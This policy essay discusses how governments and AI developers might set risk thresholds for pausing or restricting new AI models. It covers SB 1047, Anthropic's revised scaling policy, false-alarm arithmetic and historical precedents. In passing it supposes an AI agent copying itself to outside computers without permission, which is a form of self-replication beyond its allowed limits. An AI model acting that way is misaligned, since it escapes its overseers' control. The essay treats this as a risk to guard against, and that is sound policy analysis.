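In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. A later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their own thresholds but gives the state no power to block a release. By July 2026 the federal government was influencing who could use new models, but it does not appear to have published which test results would lead it to refuse.

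Britain has neither a threshold nor a power to halt a model, as the business committee complained in November. ControlAI proposes licensing developers whose models exceed set levels of computing power and general intelligence, and prohibiting abilities such as unauthorised self-replication. Computing power is easy to measure before testing a model but is only a rough guide to danger, and a company that finds a more efficient training method can stay below the limit.

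At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and more than twenty other countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks in time for the next summit. The Paris summit in February 2025 ended without any such thresholds, and Britain and the United States declined to sign its general declaration.

The Manchester Compact, which Burnham proposed on 30 November 2026, is the latest attempt. So far it consists of the four principles he described to MPs, and no agreed text or list of signatories seems to exist. UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) puts the Manchester summit in November 2027 and warns that the timetable could change dramatically. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps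 doubling every 4.7 months, it will by then be about six times what it is now.

The first principle is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. To apply this, the negotiators would have to specify which observations count as going wrong, who must report them, and who can stop the model. Agreement on one case, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers without permission, would be more useful than a broad endorsement of human control.

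In the meantime, ministers have begun to recommend precautions to the public. On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of a cyber attack. MAFF never gave shoppers comparable advice, such as to avoid cheap burgers until inspectors had checked the abattoirs.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic once committed to a procedure like the one above. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied sets of safeguards to levels of model ability, and the company would pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to pausing unilaterally.

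Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anybody if Anthropic stopped alone while competitors moved ahead. The company also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it could not put the strictest safeguards in place without help from governments and other companies. It promised regular reports on risk instead. It would still consider a delay if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

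Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, called the change understandable but feared that danger could now build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Much the same happened with BSE, where the cat, the contaminated feed and the carcasses with spinal cord were each too minor to overturn the official view.

The argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one company might only hand the lead to a less careful one. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, when it made the promise. It could have replaced that promise with one to stop at a given threshold if named rivals agreed to do the same and let outsiders check. If a company can withdraw its commitment when keeping it becomes a burden, a government that wants a dependable threshold will have to put it in law.

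Ambiguous tests would be just as much of a problem for a government, so whoever sets a threshold has to decide in advance what happens if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. One cautious answer is OpenAI's practice of treating a model as dangerous when the company "cannot rule out" the danger, but this will produce more false alarms.

### The price of false alarms

A policy can be worthwhile even if most of its alarms are false. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 new models were dangerous, and a test caught 18 of them but also flagged 98 of the 980 safe ones, about 84 per cent of its alarms would be false. By delaying all 116 flagged models, a government would prevent 18 disasters, assuming that a delay is enough to fix the problem. The policy would be worthwhile if a disaster did more than about 6.4 times as much harm as a delay.

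False alarms can also damage credibility. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and American health officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme that December because the vaccine seemed to be causing a paralysing nerve disorder in about one in 100,000 recipients. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, criticises officials for committing to vaccinate everyone when they decided to make the vaccine, though they could have made it first and waited. It also criticises them for never setting out what evidence would lead them to reconsider, but does not blame them for preparing.

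Italy's block on ChatGPT provides a little evidence about the effects of halting access to AI. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get round internet blocks. The short halt therefore disrupted these programmers' work fairly little, partly because the block was not fully effective. A halt would be far more disruptive now that companies run much of their business with AI agents.

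These drawbacks are a reason to respond in stages. After a worrying but unclear result, a regulator could limit a model to vetted users for a month while a second team repeats the test, and lift the limit automatically unless the team confirms the problem. Open-weight models need a lower threshold for delay, because a company can still publish the weights a month later, but nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.
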